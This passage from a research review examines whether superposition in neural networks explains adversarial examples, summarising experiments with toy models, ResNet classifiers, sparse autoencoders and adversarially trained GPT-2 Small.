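The correlations show that attacks on narrow layers follow the overlaps between classes. Poor accuracy doesn't explain this, because ResNet-50, a different type of image network, showed the same trend with accuracy between 94 and 98 percent. But the correlation is partly built in, because the class scores are linear in h and both lists therefore consist of dot products with the same class directions. The lists agree whenever the attack moves h roughly along w_b − w_a, and in two dimensions there are few other ways to reach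 class b.

The last column is more relevant to the cause of the vulnerability. Accuracy on blurred and noisy photos rises with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy under attack hardly changes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is not simply due to a narrow layer's lower capacity.

The same numbers are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause. At width 10, the average overlap is a fifth of what it is at width 2, yet attacks still fool the network on about 85 percent of the photos it would otherwise classify correctly, compared with about 80 percent at width 2. In the small classifier, attacks stopped succeeding once there was a dimension for every class. Something else must make the wide transformer vulnerable, possibly interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition.

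Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. In a transformer of width 384, increasing weight decay reduced the number of principal components needed to cover 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6. The correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The explanation of transfer may not apply to very accurate classifiers. The CIFAR-10 networks consistently placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. But when the researchers started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy approached 100 percent. The class directions were then about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between runs.

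Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

### Superposition as a primary cause

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They propose that an attacker can exploit overlaps between features in every layer, and that false activations in one layer help create more in the next. This would explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features they change have nothing in common except their overlap with the target. It would also explain why making a network robust tends to lower its accuracy, because the network would have to represent fewer features.

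Gorton and Lewis's strongest evidence comes from toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable to attack. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse by making networks more robust with adversarial training, in which a network learns from both attacked and ordinary inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. They were often even more robust than their number of features would suggest, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter too.

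For a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activation vectors of the more robust versions more accurately. They interpret this as less superposition and could not think of another explanation. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks activate many overlapping features.

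Both findings have other possible explanations. Activation vectors that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct, however many features they contain. And an attacked image produces activation vectors unlike those the autoencoder was trained on, and these vectors could activate additional latents even without interference.

### Robust training can raise the feature count

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction with a count based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculated the share p_i of the total activity that came from each latent. The effective number of features is

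F = e^H, where H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + …).

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one accounts for 70 percent of the activity and the other three for 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights.

Adversarial training lowered this count in some cases and raised it in others. On simple image tasks, the count as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60 percent with ten. Small networks lost features on every task, while large ones gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the count fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features if they have spare capacity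 and by dropping features if they don't.

This contradicts the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features, but not the idea that attacks exploit overlaps. The count ignores the latents' directions, so it can rise because the same latents share the activity more evenly, even if their overlap doesn't change. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count to compare networks rather than as a literal number of features.

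The two results for ResNet-18 may also be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found would also predict fewer features on such a demanding task.

### Which features robust training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) looked at which features disappear, again using toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested. In a second experiment, 30 features had values of up to 6 and the other 70 had values of at most 0.2. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while the ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

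The weak features stand for patterns that help on ordinary inputs but that a small perturbation can destroy. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to such "non-robust" features. Elimadi argues that robust training reduces superposition because it removes non-robust features, leaving the network with fewer features to represent.

The clean split depends heavily on the chosen numbers. An attack could be a tenth as long as the average input, or roughly 1 when a tenth of the features are active. That is about five times the largest value of a weak feature, so an attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. A network gains little by representing a value that an attacker can set freely.

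The experiment explains how robust training can reduce superposition, but not the increases that Bereska and colleagues found. The toy network has a fixed list of features to restore, so it can keep or drop those features but cannot add others that would help it resist attacks. The experiment therefore resolves the disagreement only for toy networks that are short of capacity.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) later extended the comparison to a language model. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once with attacks on the tokens' vectors and once without. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activation vectors with 2.65 percent less error for the model trained with attacks. When the task was to choose the correct one of two names, 1,196 of the autoencoder's latents were active for that model, compared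 with 1,612 for the other.

Both differences suggest less superposition, but they depend on the same kind of indirect measurement as the ResNet-18 results. Elimadi also found that the variance of the robust model's activation vectors was concentrated in fewer directions. This alone could make the vectors easier to reconstruct. It could even increase overlap between features, as it seemed to do in the transformers with strong weight decay.

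### What is still indirect in deep networks

In toy models, researchers can change the overlap between features and measure how the vulnerability changes. Nobody has done this for the hidden features of a deep network, whose directions are unknown. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they have no method for it. The closest attempt is the narrow layer in the CIFAR-10 transformers. It changes the overlap between classes but not between the features in earlier layers, and it barely affected the share of successful attacks.

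The evidence from hidden layers consists of how well sparse autoencoders rebuild activation vectors, how many latents are active, and how evenly the activity is spread. None of these quantities measures how much the network's own features overlap. Shi and colleagues accept that the controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but they consider it unresolved whether adversarial examples in deep networks require superposition, or how often superposition causes them. Bereska and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by building networks whose architecture limits superposition and measuring whether they are harder to attack.
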